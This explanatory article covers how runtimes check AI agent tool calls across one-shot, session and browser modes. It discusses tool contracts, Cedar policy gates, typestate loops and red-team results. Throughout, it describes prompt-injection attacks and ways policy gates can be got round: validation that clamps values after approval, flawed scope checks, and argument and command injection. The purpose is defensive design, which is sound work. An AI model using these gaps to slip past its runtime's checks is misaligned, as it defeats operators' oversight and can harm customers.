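# Execution modes for governed AI agent tools: one-shot calls, persistent sessions and browser control

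## What an execution mode is, and where a tool call can be checked

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by proposing actions and reading their results. The model produces only text, so it depends on the runtime, the ordinary software around it, to check and carry out actions such as looking up a domain name, changing a record or opening a web page. The runtime offers the model tools, each of which can run in one of three execution modes: as a program that starts, returns a result and exits; as a process that stays open while the agent sends it one input after another; or as a web browser that the agent steers. An operator who wants to check everything an agent does before it takes effect must decide what counts as one thing to check. That depends on the execution mode, as does how much a check can reveal.

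### From proposal to effect

The runtime first gives the model the user's request and a description of each available tool. The model answers with a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. *ToolClad*, a format for describing tools to agents, includes a simple example of a tool that looks up who registered a domain. The model's call contains the tool's name and one value, the domain. The runtime checks that the value is a plausible domain name or internet address, builds the command, runs it with a thirty-second limit and collects the output. It then adds that output to the text the model reads next. The model either proposes another call or finishes with an answer, and a long task may repeat this loop hundreds of times.

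Zhu and Cai (2026) describe the division of labour in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*: "The model proposes, the harness mediates, and the environment changes." Their harness is roughly the runtime together with the prompts and memory it manages. They conclude that a model can reason very well and have no power to act, while a weak model can hold broad credentials. What an agent can do to the world depends on how somebody configured the runtime, and a better model does not change that configuration.

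### Why a runtime should not trust the proposal

Prompt injection is text that an agent reads in a web page, email, document or another tool's output and treats as an instruction. *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) traces the problem to the form of the input, which reaches the model as a single sequence of tokens (word fragments) with no built-in mark of which parts carry the developer's authority. Developers train models to tend to give some parts of the input more weight than others, but this training doesn't create the boundary that a conventional program would have.

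The tendency has become much stronger. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5, no attack succeeded across 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0 percent of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5 percent with Opus 4.8. OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 are more uneven. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives a failure rate of about 0.05 percent for attacks made directly in chat and an average of 3.77 percent for instructions hidden in content that an agent processes. These figures come from different tests, so their exact ratio means little, but tools expose a model to the second kind of attack.

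A low attack success rate is also hard to turn into a guarantee of safety, because an attacker can try again. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 frontier models and succeeded at least once against each. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, agreed in June that the newer training makes injection much harder. He still advised against any deployment in which an injection could do irreversible damage, since 6,000 failed attempts do not rule out that a cleverer attacker would succeed.

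The kind of tool matters as well. VentureBeat compared Anthropic's February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attack attempts failed. In a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, and by the two-hundredth attempt the rate had reached 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. Other models have since overtaken Opus 4.6, so the percentages are dated, but they show the same model going from apparently immune to badly exposed when its environment changed.

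A runtime therefore cannot infer from a well-formed tool call that the user wanted it. *Open Agent Trust Stack (OATS)* (Wanger, 2026), a specification for runtimes that check agents' actions, classes the model and its output as untrusted, along with user prompts, retrieved documents, tool results and the agent's own memory. It classes the runtime, the policy rules, the process of writing them and the machine the runtime runs on as trusted, and human approvers and the tools' own code as partially trusted. Attackers can mislead an agent with hostile text, but an agent can also drift from the request through a series of plausible steps without any such text. A check on the proposed action can work without determining which of these happened.

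The agent can still use what it reads, and would be useless otherwise. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) separates influence from authority. In its example, an assistant prepares a report and sends it to an approved recipient. A retrieved document may supply facts for the report, and a trusted directory may supply the recipient's address, but neither can authorise the assistant to disclose the report to somebody else.

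### Validation, policy gate and sandbox

Three controls can stand between a proposal and its effect. Validation checks whether an interaction (a call, an input to a session or a browser action) is well formed under the tool contract, the file that declares the tool's arguments and how the runtime invokes it. The policy gate, a component outside the model, decides whether this agent may perform this interaction now. The sandbox uses operating-system or network confinement to limit what a running process can reach, regardless of the request. Validation cannot replace the gate, because a change of address can be well formed even when this agent should not be making it.

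Making such decisions in code, outside the model, is already common. *Policy as code*, part of the documentation for the AI assistant OpenClaw, lists Claude Code, Codex and Goose as other agents that gate approvals this way. It treats sandboxing and tool policy as separate decisions. Microsoft has published a specification, independent of runtime and policy language, for where in an agent's loop the checks should happen.

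The principles behind these controls are much older than language models. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight, which they offered as warnings rather than absolute rules. Two bear directly on agents. Least privilege means that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of permissions the job requires, chiefly to limit the damage from an accident or error. Complete mediation means that "every access to every object must be checked for authority." Saltzer and Schroeder added that this requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and that designers should be sceptical of any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since.

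Agents make both principles harder to apply. Least privilege depends on somebody knowing what the job requires, but an agent picks its own route to a goal, and Zhou and Zhang point out that different routes need different permissions. Complete mediation is harder because one action by an agent can set off effects across several tools, other agents and outside services, so a runtime can check every request and still leave some of the effects unchecked. The condition about sources is also hard to meet, because a runtime can establish which agent made a call but generally not whether the user's request or a sentence on some web page led the model to make it.

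### The three modes

Execution modes differ in what persists from one interaction to the next, who composes the final action, and what the policy gate can inspect.

In one-shot mode, each call starts a fresh execution that returns a result and ends. The tool keeps no state between calls, but its outside effects, such as a changed record, persist. Under a contract like those of *ToolClad*, the agent supplies typed values and the runtime composes the command from a fixed template, so the agent never writes or sees the command. This mode is the easiest to check because the gate can inspect the whole request at once. This check doesn't cover what the program does after it starts, so the sandbox has to help there.

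A session keeps a process running and preserves its state, such as a login, a working directory or an unfinished database transaction. ToolClad's examples include psql and redis-cli, command-line clients for two widely used databases. The agent supplies each input, and the program interprets it based on everything that came before. A gate that checks only the latest input may therefore miss context that determines the input's effect. For instance, the command that commits a database transaction is the same whether the transaction contains one change or ten thousand.

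Browser mode lets the agent navigate, read and act in a web browser that the runtime operates. Cookies, logins, open tabs and half-filled forms persist between actions, and the website keeps further state on its own servers, which the runtime can't inspect. When the agent clicks a button, the website's code turns that click into a request to a server. The gate can inspect the action, the page's address and perhaps the button's label. Zhu and Cai list other things that can change what a click means, including which element has focus, the timing, the window layout, a passing notification and hidden application state. They describe a trade-off between typed calls and graphical control. A typed call names its operation and arguments, so a service can validate and record it. Graphical control loses much of that clarity but works with software that has no programming interface.

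The names of the modes come from OATS, whose section 6.3 sets them out with the check that each should receive:

| Mode | How the tool runs | When the gate evaluates |
|---|---|---|
| Oneshot | A single invocation that returns its results | At each invocation |
| Session | A running process behind a pseudo-terminal, with validation of every interaction | At each interaction |
| Browser | A governed browser under CDP or Playwright, with limits on navigation | At each action |

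A pseudo-terminal lets software type into a program as a person would at a keyboard. The Chrome DevTools Protocol (CDP) lets a program inspect and control a Chrome browser, and Playwright is a library for automating browsers. The Zenodo record of *Open Agent Trust Stack (OATS)* (2026) dates version 1.1.0 of the specification to 17 April 2026.

Wanger recommends that tool contracts support all three modes in the table, but an implementer may leave one out with a documented reason. The absolute requirement in OATS is that the gate runs before every tool dispatch. OATS defines an action as a discrete operation that the agent requests against a tool, so the gate checks each request as one action, however much it changes. One line typed into a database session may alter a single row or a whole database table. The table of modes does not specify whether filling in a form is one browser action or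 a dozen, so a runtime's designer has to decide.

The three-way division is best treated as one company's useful vocabulary rather than an industry standard. ThirdKey developed *Open Agent Trust Stack (OATS)*, ToolClad and Symbiont, the only runtime that informed the OATS specification. Wanger counts this among the specification's limitations and notes that nobody had yet built an independent implementation and tested it for conformance. Version 1.3.0 of OATS, which followed on 19 May 2026, keeps the same core requirements.

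Tools of these kinds also exist outside ThirdKey. The package *terminal-mcp* gives agents persistent terminal sessions and logs each command, though logging alone doesn't block anything. Cloudflare's *How Code Mode works* distinguishes connectors that need resources lasting beyond a single call, such as browser sessions, database transactions and temporary workspaces. Cloudflare has its own runtime, and its distinction is close to the OATS division.

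Some tools fit more than one category. In Cloudflare's *Browser agent*, the model writes JavaScript that drives a browser through CDP, and each call opens a new browser session, runs the code and closes the session. Judged by what survives a call, this is a one-shot tool. But the agent writes the entire program, and a gate that checks the code in advance cannot predict what the pages will contain when the code runs. Other tools keep no session open but may still behave as if they did. The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools, keeps no state between requests in its core. As Zhu and Cai note, a tool can still return a handle, an identifier that the model passes back in later calls, so calls that look separate may together behave like a session. For such tools, it is safer to rely on the answers to the three questions than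 on the label in the contract.

### The example of order 4821

A customer tells an online shop that the delivery address on order 4821 is wrong and gives the right one. An AI support agent reads the message and must correct the address. The shop could give the agent a one-shot command that takes an order number and a new address. It could open a database session in which the agent finds and updates the order. Or it could put the agent in a browser on the shop's admin page, where it would search for the order and edit the form much as an employee does.

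The agent has the same authority each time. It may change only the delivery address of order 4821, so it may not issue a refund, alter the price or touch another customer's order. The customer's message is also the same each time. Because it comes from outside the shop, it could contain text that the agent takes for an instruction.

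## Tool contracts and the policy gate

In the example of order 4821, the shop can give its agent a command that only changes delivery addresses. To do so, somebody at the shop has to write a tool contract. OATS, Wanger's specification for agent runtimes, defines a contract as six parts: κ = (name, Π, τ, σ, μ, ρ). The right-hand column of this table shows what the shop might write for each part.

| Part | What the author declares | A contract for changing an address |
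|---|---|---|
| name | The tool's name | `change_address` |
| Π | The parameters, each with a name, a type, constraints and a mark for whether the agent must supply it | `order_id`, a whole number from 1 to 99999, and `address`, a line of text, both compulsory |
| τ | The invocation template | `orders set-address {order_id} {address}` |
| σ | The output schema, which describes the structure of a correct result | An order number and the stored address |
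| μ | Policy labels, the names by which policy rules refer to the tool | Action `change_address` on resource `orders` |
| ρ | The risk tier | Medium |

Each type has a test for whether a value is valid. OATS lists ten types, including integers, web addresses, file paths, enums (one value from a fixed list) and scope targets, which are hosts or network addresses that must lie inside the tool's declared scope. The agent proposes a set of named values, p. If every value passes its test, the runtime puts the values into the template to produce the runnable action, τ(p). As long as the runtime keeps a value from acting as a second command, the agent can use this tool only to set a valid address on a valid order and cannot use it to issue a refund.

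Anyone who can edit the contract can widen what the agent can do. OATS therefore requires contracts to support signatures that cover the whole file, and requires the runtime to reject a contract whose signature fails verification. A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the file since its publisher signed it, but the publisher may still have chosen bad limits.

### One call, from proposal to record

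The *ToolClad* documentation for Symbiont, ThirdKey's own runtime, divides a call into nine steps. When Symbiont starts, it loads the contracts, generates a schema from each one to describe the tool to the model, and filters the list to the tools this agent may see. The model then proposes a call, here `change_address` with order 4821 and the customer's new address. The policy gate evaluates the proposal, ToolClad validates the arguments, and the runtime executes the command. It then writes an evidence record and returns the result to the model.

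Symbiont's gate can use Cedar, a language for writing permissions that Amazon Web Services published in 2023. A Cedar request has a principal (who is acting), an action, a resource and a context, which holds any other facts a rule might need. In symbi, Symbiont's command-line program, the context contains the tool's input, so a rule can depend on the arguments. The shop's rule could be:

```cedar
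permit (
  principal == Agent::"support",
  action == Action::"change_address",
  resource
)
when { context.tool_input.order_id == 4821 };
```

To evaluate the rule, Cedar substitutes the values in the request for these variables and simplifies the expression. If no `permit` rule matches, Cedar denies the request, so the shop doesn't need a rule against refunds or a separate rule for each of its other orders.

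ToolClad can generate Cedar rules from a contract, but they are much looser than the rule above. For a low-risk tool, the generated rule lets any principal run the tool with any arguments. For a high-risk tool with human approval, the rule also requires that somebody has approved the call. Under the low-risk rule, the support agent could change the address on every order in the shop. The condition that limits the agent to order 4821 has to come from somebody who knows the task, or from software that reads the order number from the customer's support ticket.

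Cedar answers only allow or deny, while OATS requires a gate to support five decisions:

- **Allow:** the action proceeds.
- **Deny:** the runtime blocks the action and gives the model the reason, so that it can try something else.
- **Modify:** the gate replaces the action with an altered one, for instance a search of one customer's orders in place of a search of all orders.
- **Step-up:** the action waits for a person's approval, as it might if the parcel had already left the warehouse.
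- **Defer:** the action waits because the available information is missing or contradictory, as it would be if the customer had sent two different addresses.

An action that waits too long for approval is denied, and a deferred action that times out is also denied by default. A runtime that uses Cedar has to implement the extra outcomes outside Cedar. Converge, another project based on Cedar, adds one outcome, escalation to a human. Symbiont's *Reasoning Loop Guide*, published with version 1.8.0, lists allow, deny and modify. The overview of a later version, Symbiont's *symbi 1.15.1*, declares conformance with every core requirement of OATS, which would include all five decisions. It describes how the runtime can route a denied action to a person for approval, but does not describe deferral.

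After execution, the runtime wraps the result in an evidence envelope, a structured record of the call. ToolClad's sample envelope contains the exact command, the time, the duration, the exit code, any error output and a hash of the results. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes, so it can reveal later tampering. But if the shop's order program wrongly reports success, the envelope preserves the wrong report.

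OATS also requires the envelope to contain the validated parameters, the policy decision that authorised the call and the identity behind it. ToolClad's sample has no fields for the decision or the identity, so an investigator would have to look for them in the runtime's journal. The journal is a signed log in which each entry includes a hash of the previous one, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. In the 1.8.0 guide, however, the journal's entry for a policy evaluation records only how many actions the gate considered and how many it denied. From the envelope and this entry, an investigator could tell that the command for order 4821 ran, but not which rule allowed it.

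### A gate that the model cannot influence

Wanger rules out having a second language model judge each proposal. Text that misleads the agent might mislead the judge too. The gate must receive typed data: the tool's name, the operation, the parameters, the agent's identity and the accumulated context of the task. It must not receive the model's reasoning or anything else that it would have to interpret as language. It must not share writable memory with the model's software or offer any function that would let the model change an evaluation in progress.

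OATS accepts three ways of achieving this. The strongest isolation comes from a separate process that exchanges only serialised messages with the rest of the runtime. A separate thread that receives immutable messages gives weaker isolation, and an ordinary function call gives the weakest. A developer who uses a function call must show, by code review or static analysis, that the gate and the model's software share no mutable data.

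These rules stop the model from changing how the gate decides, but the model still chooses the values the gate checks. A delivery address, for example, is free text inside a typed field. The gate can compare it with a list or measure its length, but it doesn't interpret its meaning. If an injected sentence leads the agent to propose an attacker's address for order 4821, the gate, working as designed, approves the call because the order number matches the rule, and the parcel goes to the attacker.

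An independent gate also gives little protection if some part of the program can skip it. Symbiont, which is written in Rust, runs its agents in a cycle of four phases: Observe, Reason, Gate and Act. It uses typestate, a technique that gives each phase its own type, so the compiler rejects any code that takes the phases out of order. The four types are `Reasoning`, `PolicyCheck`, `ToolDispatching` and `Observing`.

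Every tool call that this loop dispatches has been through the policy gate. The only operation available on a loop in the `Reasoning` state returns a loop in the `PolicyCheck` state. The only operation available there is the policy check, which returns a loop in the `ToolDispatching` state, the only state that can run tools. Each operation also uses up the loop object it started from, so a program can't keep an old copy and take another route. The compiler checks this for all paths, including those that a test suite's authors didn't think of.

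*Typestate-Enforced Agent Loops* (2026), a companion preprint to OATS, extends the guarantee to the approved action itself, so code that swaps in a different action between the policy check and the dispatch does not compile. The project's automated tests confirm that the compiler rejects five deliberately illegal programs.

The typestate proof covers only code inside the loop. A plugin, a library written in another language, code loaded at runtime, or a process that sends its own network requests from inside the sandbox could call a tool directly. Wanger therefore recommends at least one form of isolation alongside typestate. Typestate provides what Saltzer and Schroeder call complete mediation for one loop in one program, but an operator needs it for the whole machine.

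The proof also holds regardless of what the gate decides. The introductory example in Symbiont's guide uses a permissive gate, intended for development and testing, that allows every action, yet the program compiles and satisfies the guarantee in full. According to Symbiont, its gates have failed closed by default since version 1.14.0, meaning they refuse an action when they cannot reach a decision. For languages whose compilers cannot enforce typestate, OATS allows run-time checks if tests cover every path to a tool and the developer documents the remaining risk.

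### Which check comes first

Symbiont's documentation puts the policy gate at step five and validation at step six, and *ToolClad* describes the same order. OATS is inconsistent about this order. Its section on gate independence requires the gate to receive validated parameters, but its description of the four phases places validation in the Act phase, after the gate.

The order of validation and the policy check makes no difference to safety if validation only accepts or rejects, because an action has to pass both checks and both look at the same values. The order can matter when validation changes a value. For example, ToolClad's integer type has a clamp option that changes an out-of-range number to the nearest permitted one.

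Suppose the shop has archived its orders below 5000, and the contract sets 5000 as the minimum for `order_id` with clamping switched on. The agent proposes changing the delivery address on order 4821. The gate checks 4821 against the rule, finds a match and allows the call. Validation then raises the number to 5000, and the runtime changes the address on order 5000, which belongs to another customer. If validation had run first, the gate would have checked 5000 and denied the call.

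A careful author wouldn't clamp an order number, but clamping is a natural choice for quantities and can cause the same problem there. For example, a network scanner's contract might set a minimum rate of 500 packets per second, while a policy limits scans of one fragile network to 100. If the agent proposes 50, the gate allows it, but clamping then raises the rate to 500. The gate may also deny a proposal far above the contract's maximum even though the clamped value would have been acceptable, but that error is only a nuisance.

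Validation can also change a value in ways other than clamping. OATS gives each type a function that strips dangerous characters. According to Wanger, version 1.3.0 of the specification also recommends removing invisible characters from text and converting variant forms of a character to a standard one. ToolClad resolves symbolic links in file paths, so the gate might approve a harmless-looking path that leads to a different file.

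Typestate doesn't close this gap because Symbiont's executor builds the command after receiving the approved action. Typestate prevents the program from swapping that action for another before dispatch, but it doesn't prevent changes made while the executor builds the command.

Validating first also has drawbacks. ToolClad's type for credential files checks whether the file exists, so an agent with no permission to use the tool could learn from the error messages which files exist. The modify decision is also a problem, because a gate that alters an action after validation may introduce values that were never validated. The safest rule is to allow no changes between the last check and execution, and to repeat the checks if something does change.

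*From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds a specification around this rule. Its gate evaluates one action in its final form, with every parameter filled in. If anything relevant changes afterwards, the action is denied or evaluated again. Approval can support a grant that the runtime can use only once, and only for that action. In each of 100 trials of an implementation for money transfers, 32 processes tried to use the same grant at the same moment, and exactly one succeeded. Wu and colleagues state that such a gate doesn't establish that the action matches what the human wanted, or that the software carries it out faithfully.

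*Tool-Use Binding* (2026), an Internet-Draft from August, ties authority to a digest (hash) of the arguments and blocks the call until a local enforcer has verified that authority. This helps only if the enforcer computes the digest after all clamping and cleaning, because a digest of the model's original arguments would still match even if the tool ran with a different number.

ToolClad already applies the same reasoning to the contract. If somebody reloads a contract after a call is planned but before it runs, the executor detects the new version and rejects the call.

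### Schemas that only inform the model

A schema can describe a tool's arguments without enforcing any limits on them. Cloudflare's *Browser integration* documents a form of Code Mode in which the model writes a short JavaScript program that calls several of a web page's tools. The developer describes each tool's arguments in JSON Schema, a standard format for describing data structure, and Code Mode turns the description into typed functions for the model to read. The function that creates the tool doesn't check arguments against the schema at run time, so Cloudflare tells developers to validate untrusted input inside each tool where necessary.

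ToolClad, like Code Mode, generates a schema for the model to read. If the schema declares that `order_id` is a whole number, the model will nearly always supply one in either system. When it doesn't, whether through error or because of an injection, ToolClad stops the call, while Code Mode passes it to the tool.

ToolClad enforces only half of its contract. Wanger has the executor validate a tool's output before returning it to the agent, but in Symbiont, *ToolClad* only warns about output with the wrong structure and still lets it through. Tool output is one of the main routes by which injected text reaches a model, although a structural check would catch little of it because a valid text field can contain a hostile sentence.

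### Whether a dangerous action "cannot be expressed"

Wanger's main argument for contracts is that they do better than interception, in which an agent formulates any action it likes and a security system decides whether to block it. With a contract, as *ToolClad* puts it, "the dangerous action cannot be expressed". The argument has these steps:

1. The agent can act only by filling in the parameters of tools that have contracts.
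2. The runtime rejects any value that fails the contract's tests.
3. The runtime builds each action from a fixed template and the accepted values.
4. So every action that runs is one that some contract allows.
5. No action that a contract allows is dangerous.
6. So the agent can't carry out a dangerous action.

The comparison with interception also depends on the premise that an interceptor works from a list of dangerous actions and that no such list can be complete.

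The first four steps of the argument hold up well for tools with contracts. Wanger acknowledges that it covers only those tools, and that an agent which reaches the network by another route needs a sandbox around it. The argument depends mostly on the claim that no allowed action is dangerous, which the contract's author has to make true. This is feasible when a parameter accepts only "standard" or "express", because the author can examine both values, but an address field accepts more values than anyone could examine.

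A valid value can also be the wrong one. Order 4822 is as well formed as order 4821, and so is a thief's address compared with a customer's. The Cedar rule handles the order number, but it does so by intercepting a well-formed action and deciding whether to block it, which is the method that contracts are supposed to improve on. The address is harder because the agent has to enter a value that the shop didn't know in advance. Checking where the value came from could help. Zhou and Zhang describe ToolFence, a system that tests whether sensitive arguments come from permitted sources. The shop could use this approach to require that the address come from the customer's own message and not from, say, a note that somebody else attached to the order. It would not help if an impostor sent the message.

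The comparison also assumes that sandboxes work from a list of forbidden things, which they need not do. Cloudflare's Code Mode sandbox starts from a browser policy that blocks all resources except the scripts needed to run the generated code, and a developer has to allow anything else. Symbiont's Cedar gate also denies by default. The complaint about incomplete lists therefore applies to deny-lists, whether or not the system intercepts actions.

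Contracts keep a narrower advantage over sandboxes because they set limits by operation, while a sandbox controls access to hosts, files and system calls. If the shop's order server handles both address changes and refunds, a sandbox that lets the agent reach the server for address changes generally lets it reach the server for refunds too. A contract can allow the address change alone.

Wanger concedes that this precision makes the runtime reject legitimate new uses of a tool until somebody updates the contract. Wanger also concedes that this friction grows with the rate at which tools change, and that nobody has measured it. According to *ToolClad*, all its types reject ampersands, round brackets and other characters with special meanings in a command shell, so the address tool would soon return an error for a customer at "Flat 2 (rear)" or "Hill & Sons".

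Contracts need upkeep, but they also replace much of the custom work that teams otherwise repeat for each tool. *ToolClad* lists seven pieces of this work, from cleaning arguments to writing policies. A greater danger than upkeep is that a busy author will loosen a contract to save effort. A database tool with one text parameter called `query` may have a name, a type, a template and a risk tier, but if its validator accepts ordinary SQL, the agent can request almost anything the database can do.

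Tool contracts remove whole classes of action, which is useful even when some of the remaining actions are harmful. For example, an agent that can only change addresses can't empty the shop's bank account. The safety a contract adds depends on how narrow its parameters are, and a claim that dangerous actions are impossible to express needs checking for each contract separately.

### The developer's tests

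ThirdKey reports its results in three preprints that accompany OATS: one on typestate loops, one on ToolClad's argument contracts and one comparing Symbiont with other ways of running an agent. According to Wanger, the preprints together support five of OATS's seven core requirements.

For the typestate study, ThirdKey ran nine hosted models, including GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, through Symbiont in April 2026 with adversarial prompts. In 874 runs, the models made 263 attempts to call a forbidden tool, and Symbiont refused all of them before execution. Attempts are a more informative denominator than runs, because in many runs the model tried nothing that the gate had to stop. If the attempts were independent, the gate's true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.1 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

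A gate that refused every call would also get a perfect score, so its effect on legitimate work matters too. *Typestate-Enforced Agent Loops* reports 813 runs of ordinary tasks in which the gate refused no calls from eight of the nine models. The ninth, gpt-oss-20b, had misinterpreted its task, and the preprint counts those refusals as correct. Across all the tests, Cedar refused 642 calls and the executor refused 34. If those runs followed the documented order, the executor's later check stopped 34 calls that the gate had allowed.

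These figures are good evidence that the parts of Symbiont work together as designed. They are weaker evidence of security in a real deployment, because the researchers decided in advance which calls were forbidden and wrote the policy to match. A permitted call with a valid but harmful argument would not be counted among the 263.

In the comparison study, Wanger reports no escapes in 560 trials of four kinds of attack against Symbiont. With the same lures, 88 to 98 percent of attacks escaped from two kinds of Python system, one permissive and one isolated in a Docker container. If the trials were independent, the 95 percent upper bound on Symbiont's true escape rate is about 0.5 percent. That bound covers only attacks like those tested, so new kinds of attack could succeed more often.

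The gap between the systems is real, but it partly results from what ThirdKey compared. A container limits which files and processes a program can reach. It has no rule about which tool calls a particular agent may make, so it can hardly stop a call that uses only permitted access. The results summary lists no Python system with an equivalent policy gate. Including one would show how much of the benefit comes from contracts and typestate and how much from having any policy at all. Version 1.1.0 of OATS had proposed a test closer to that. It would have kept the tasks, tools, model and credentials the same, included a deny-list policy among the baselines, and added runs that removed one layer of OATS at a time.

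Wanger reports that the contract defences caught hostile inputs of all eight types of argument injection tested. Attacks carried in the content of a text field were more successful. Even with full text cleaning on, about 16 percent of them succeeded with GPT-5, compared with 1 to 4 percent with six of the seven other models tested. Wanger attributes these successes to the limits of matching text against fixed patterns. A plausible explanation for the higher rate with GPT-5 is that a more capable model finds more ways to write the same harmful content, in which case pattern matching will do worse as models improve. Typed parameters offer little protection against these attacks because the harm lies in the meaning of text that is itself valid.

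The published summaries of the three preprints mention no runs in session or browser mode. Symbiont comes with four example contracts, for looking up domain registrations, looking up DNS records, fetching a web page and scanning a network. All four are one-shot, and a developer has to enable the other two modes through optional features. The reported success rates are therefore evidence about individual calls. They don't show how the gate performs when a database session already has an open transaction, or when the effect of a click depends on the web page.

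## One-shot calls

A one-shot call leaves no process behind, so the next call inherits no variables, open files or login from it. However, its effects usually last. When the shop's agent changes the address on order 4821, the program that makes the change may exit within a second, but the new address stays in the database until somebody changes it again.

The difference matters most when a call fails halfway. If the runtime stops the program at its time limit, the program may already have written the address, and an agent told only about the timeout will probably try again. Writing the same address twice does no harm, but a second refund costs the shop money. One protection is an idempotency key, an identifier that stays the same when a caller repeats a request, so the receiving system can recognise the repeat. The gateway in InfoQ's *Building a Least-Privilege AI Agent Gateway for Infrastructure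 Automation* attaches such a key to each job in its queue. The key comes from the agent's arguments, though, so it works only if the agent sends the same key when it retries.

### From typed values to a running program

Suppose the customer has saved the new address in their account, where it is number 302. The shop can then avoid free text altogether and offer a command that takes two whole numbers:

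```toml
[args.order_id]
position = 1
type = "integer"
min = 1
max = 99999
required = true

[args.address_id]
position = 2
type = "integer"
min = 1
required = true

[command]
template = "orders use-address {order_id} {address_id}"
```

The runtime tests these values and fills in the template as it would for any contract. *ToolClad* documents three further protections:

- The runtime rejects characters that have a special meaning in a command shell, such as semicolons, pipes, dollar signs and line breaks.
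- It starts the program directly from a list of arguments, without a shell.
- If the program exceeds its time limit, the runtime kills it along with the other processes in its group.

A shell is a program that reads a line of text and works out which programs to run. It treats a semicolon as a separator between commands. If a runtime pastes an agent's value into such a line, the value can add a second command, which is called command injection. The programming course Boot.dev gives the example of a web form for looking up domain names, where text after a semicolon deletes the server's uploaded files.

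Direct execution starts the program without a shell. The runtime asks the operating system to start `orders` and passes it three separate strings: `use-address`, `4821` and `302`. If one of them contained a semicolon, `orders` would receive it as an ordinary character, and the text after it couldn't start a second program.

This depends on splitting the template into arguments before filling in the agent's values. If the runtime fills in the values first and then splits the line at spaces, a value containing a space becomes two arguments, and the agent gains an argument that the author never declared. Filling in the values first is tempting because some placeholders stand for several arguments. In ToolClad's contract for a network scanner, for example, the choice "full" expands into three options. Splitting that text is safe because the contract's author wrote it.

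The ban on special characters is useful even when the runtime doesn't use a shell, because the program it starts may call one itself. The function *validate_arg_value* rejects these characters for this reason, since it guards calls to `just`, a command runner that passes its recipes to a shell. According to the documentation for the shell_sanitize library, commands sent over SSH raise the same problem because the remote machine interprets them with a shell.

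The ban can also make up for a fault in the runtime. According to ToolClad's documentation, commands run directly, but version 1.9.1 of Symbi, the package that contains Symbiont's runtime, joined the command into one line and passed it to a shell. Only the character check then prevented a text argument from starting a second command. The same code read the contract's time limit but never applied it to the command. This version dates from April 2026, and later versions may behave differently. These faults are a reason for operators to test the installed runtime, which they can do with two harmless programs: one that prints its arguments on separate lines, and one that sleeps for longer than its limit.

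Time limits also fail when they cover only the program that the runtime started. King's *Kill shell tool process groups on timeout* describes a bug in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which killed a timed-out command's process but not that process's children. A development web server could leave children running that held the terminal open, and Codex would then hang. King's fix puts each command in its own process group and kills the whole group on timeout.

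Anyone relying on the evidence envelope also needs to check what its hash covers. In version 1.9.1, Symbi hashed the program's standard output before trimming and parsing it, and did not hash the error output. The envelope contained the parsed result, so an investigator needed a separate copy of the original output to verify the hash.

### Order 4821 with two numbers

The shop also wants to limit the tool to orders that are still in the warehouse, which currently have numbers from 4700 to 4990. This range is the tool's scope. The table shows four wrong proposals and what the type and scope checks do with each:

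| Order | Address | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4821B | 302 | Validation refuses the call because 4821B is not a whole number |
| 312 | 302 | The scope check refuses the call because order 312 has already left |
| 4822 | 302 | Both checks pass, but the order belongs to another customer |
| 4821 | 303 | Both checks pass, but the address belongs to another customer |

The shop's Cedar rule stops the call for order 4822 but not the last proposal, because the rule does not check the address number. Order 4821 and address 303 are both real, but the combination is wrong. A type tests one value at a time, so it cannot catch this. The best place for the check is the order program, which can look up whether the order and the address have the same owner. A check there would also catch the mistake if a human employee made it.

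The shop would have to build its own scope check for orders, because the one in version 1.9.1 of Symbi covered internet addresses, address ranges and domain names, but not business records. For a range, it tested the address written at the start and ignored the range's width. If the scope allowed 256 addresses, a request for a range of 16.7 million could pass if it was written with one of those 256. The exclusion list blocked an excluded address by itself but not a range that contained it. A sound check would require the whole range to lie inside the scope and to contain no excluded address.

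### Values that a program reads as options

Most command-line programs treat an argument that begins with a hyphen as an option, which can change what the program does. An agent that controls an ordinary value may therefore be able to switch on an option that the contract's author never offered. This is called argument injection. Direct execution does not prevent it, because the runtime passes the value intact as a single argument and the program still parses it as an option.

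GCVE's *CWE-88*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, links 762 recorded vulnerabilities to this cause. An August 2026 advisory in GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* concerns software that passes web addresses to the video downloader yt-dlp. The downloader could read a supplied value as one of its own options before any check of the web address. According to the advisory, nobody had demonstrated full code execution in the case tested, and the severity score is only medium, but the flaw affected every place where the software called yt-dlp.

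Adding the hyphen to the list of banned characters would be a poor fix, because domain names, dates and street names contain hyphens. A contract can deal with the problem in narrower ways:

- A list of fixed choices leaves the agent no room to invent an option.
- A pattern can require text to begin with a letter or digit.
- A whole number needs a minimum of zero or more, because a negative number starts with a hyphen.
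- The template can put a bare double hyphen before the agent's values, which many programs take to mean that no more options follow.

The minimum of 1 on both numbers already protects the address command.

### Where the character rule fails

*ToolClad*'s ban on ampersands, which would stop a delivery to "Hill & Sons", also applies to its type for web addresses. Web addresses use ampersands to separate query parameters, so the documented rule would reject an address such as `https://shop.example/search?order=4821&page=2`, even though the ampersand is harmless with direct execution. According to the ToolClad code library's documentation, string types reject these characters "by default". Arguments also have a `sanitize` field, which may let an author relax the rule, but the documentation doesn't explain it.

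An author can usually avoid the problem by writing the ampersand into the template and asking the agent for the order number and page separately, which also gives the agent less freedom. This doesn't work for a tool that must open whatever link a customer sends.

Another exception to the ban on semicolons is *ToolClad*'s argument type for Metasploit, a security testing framework. The type's values are settings separated by semicolons, so if it works, the ban can't apply to every type.

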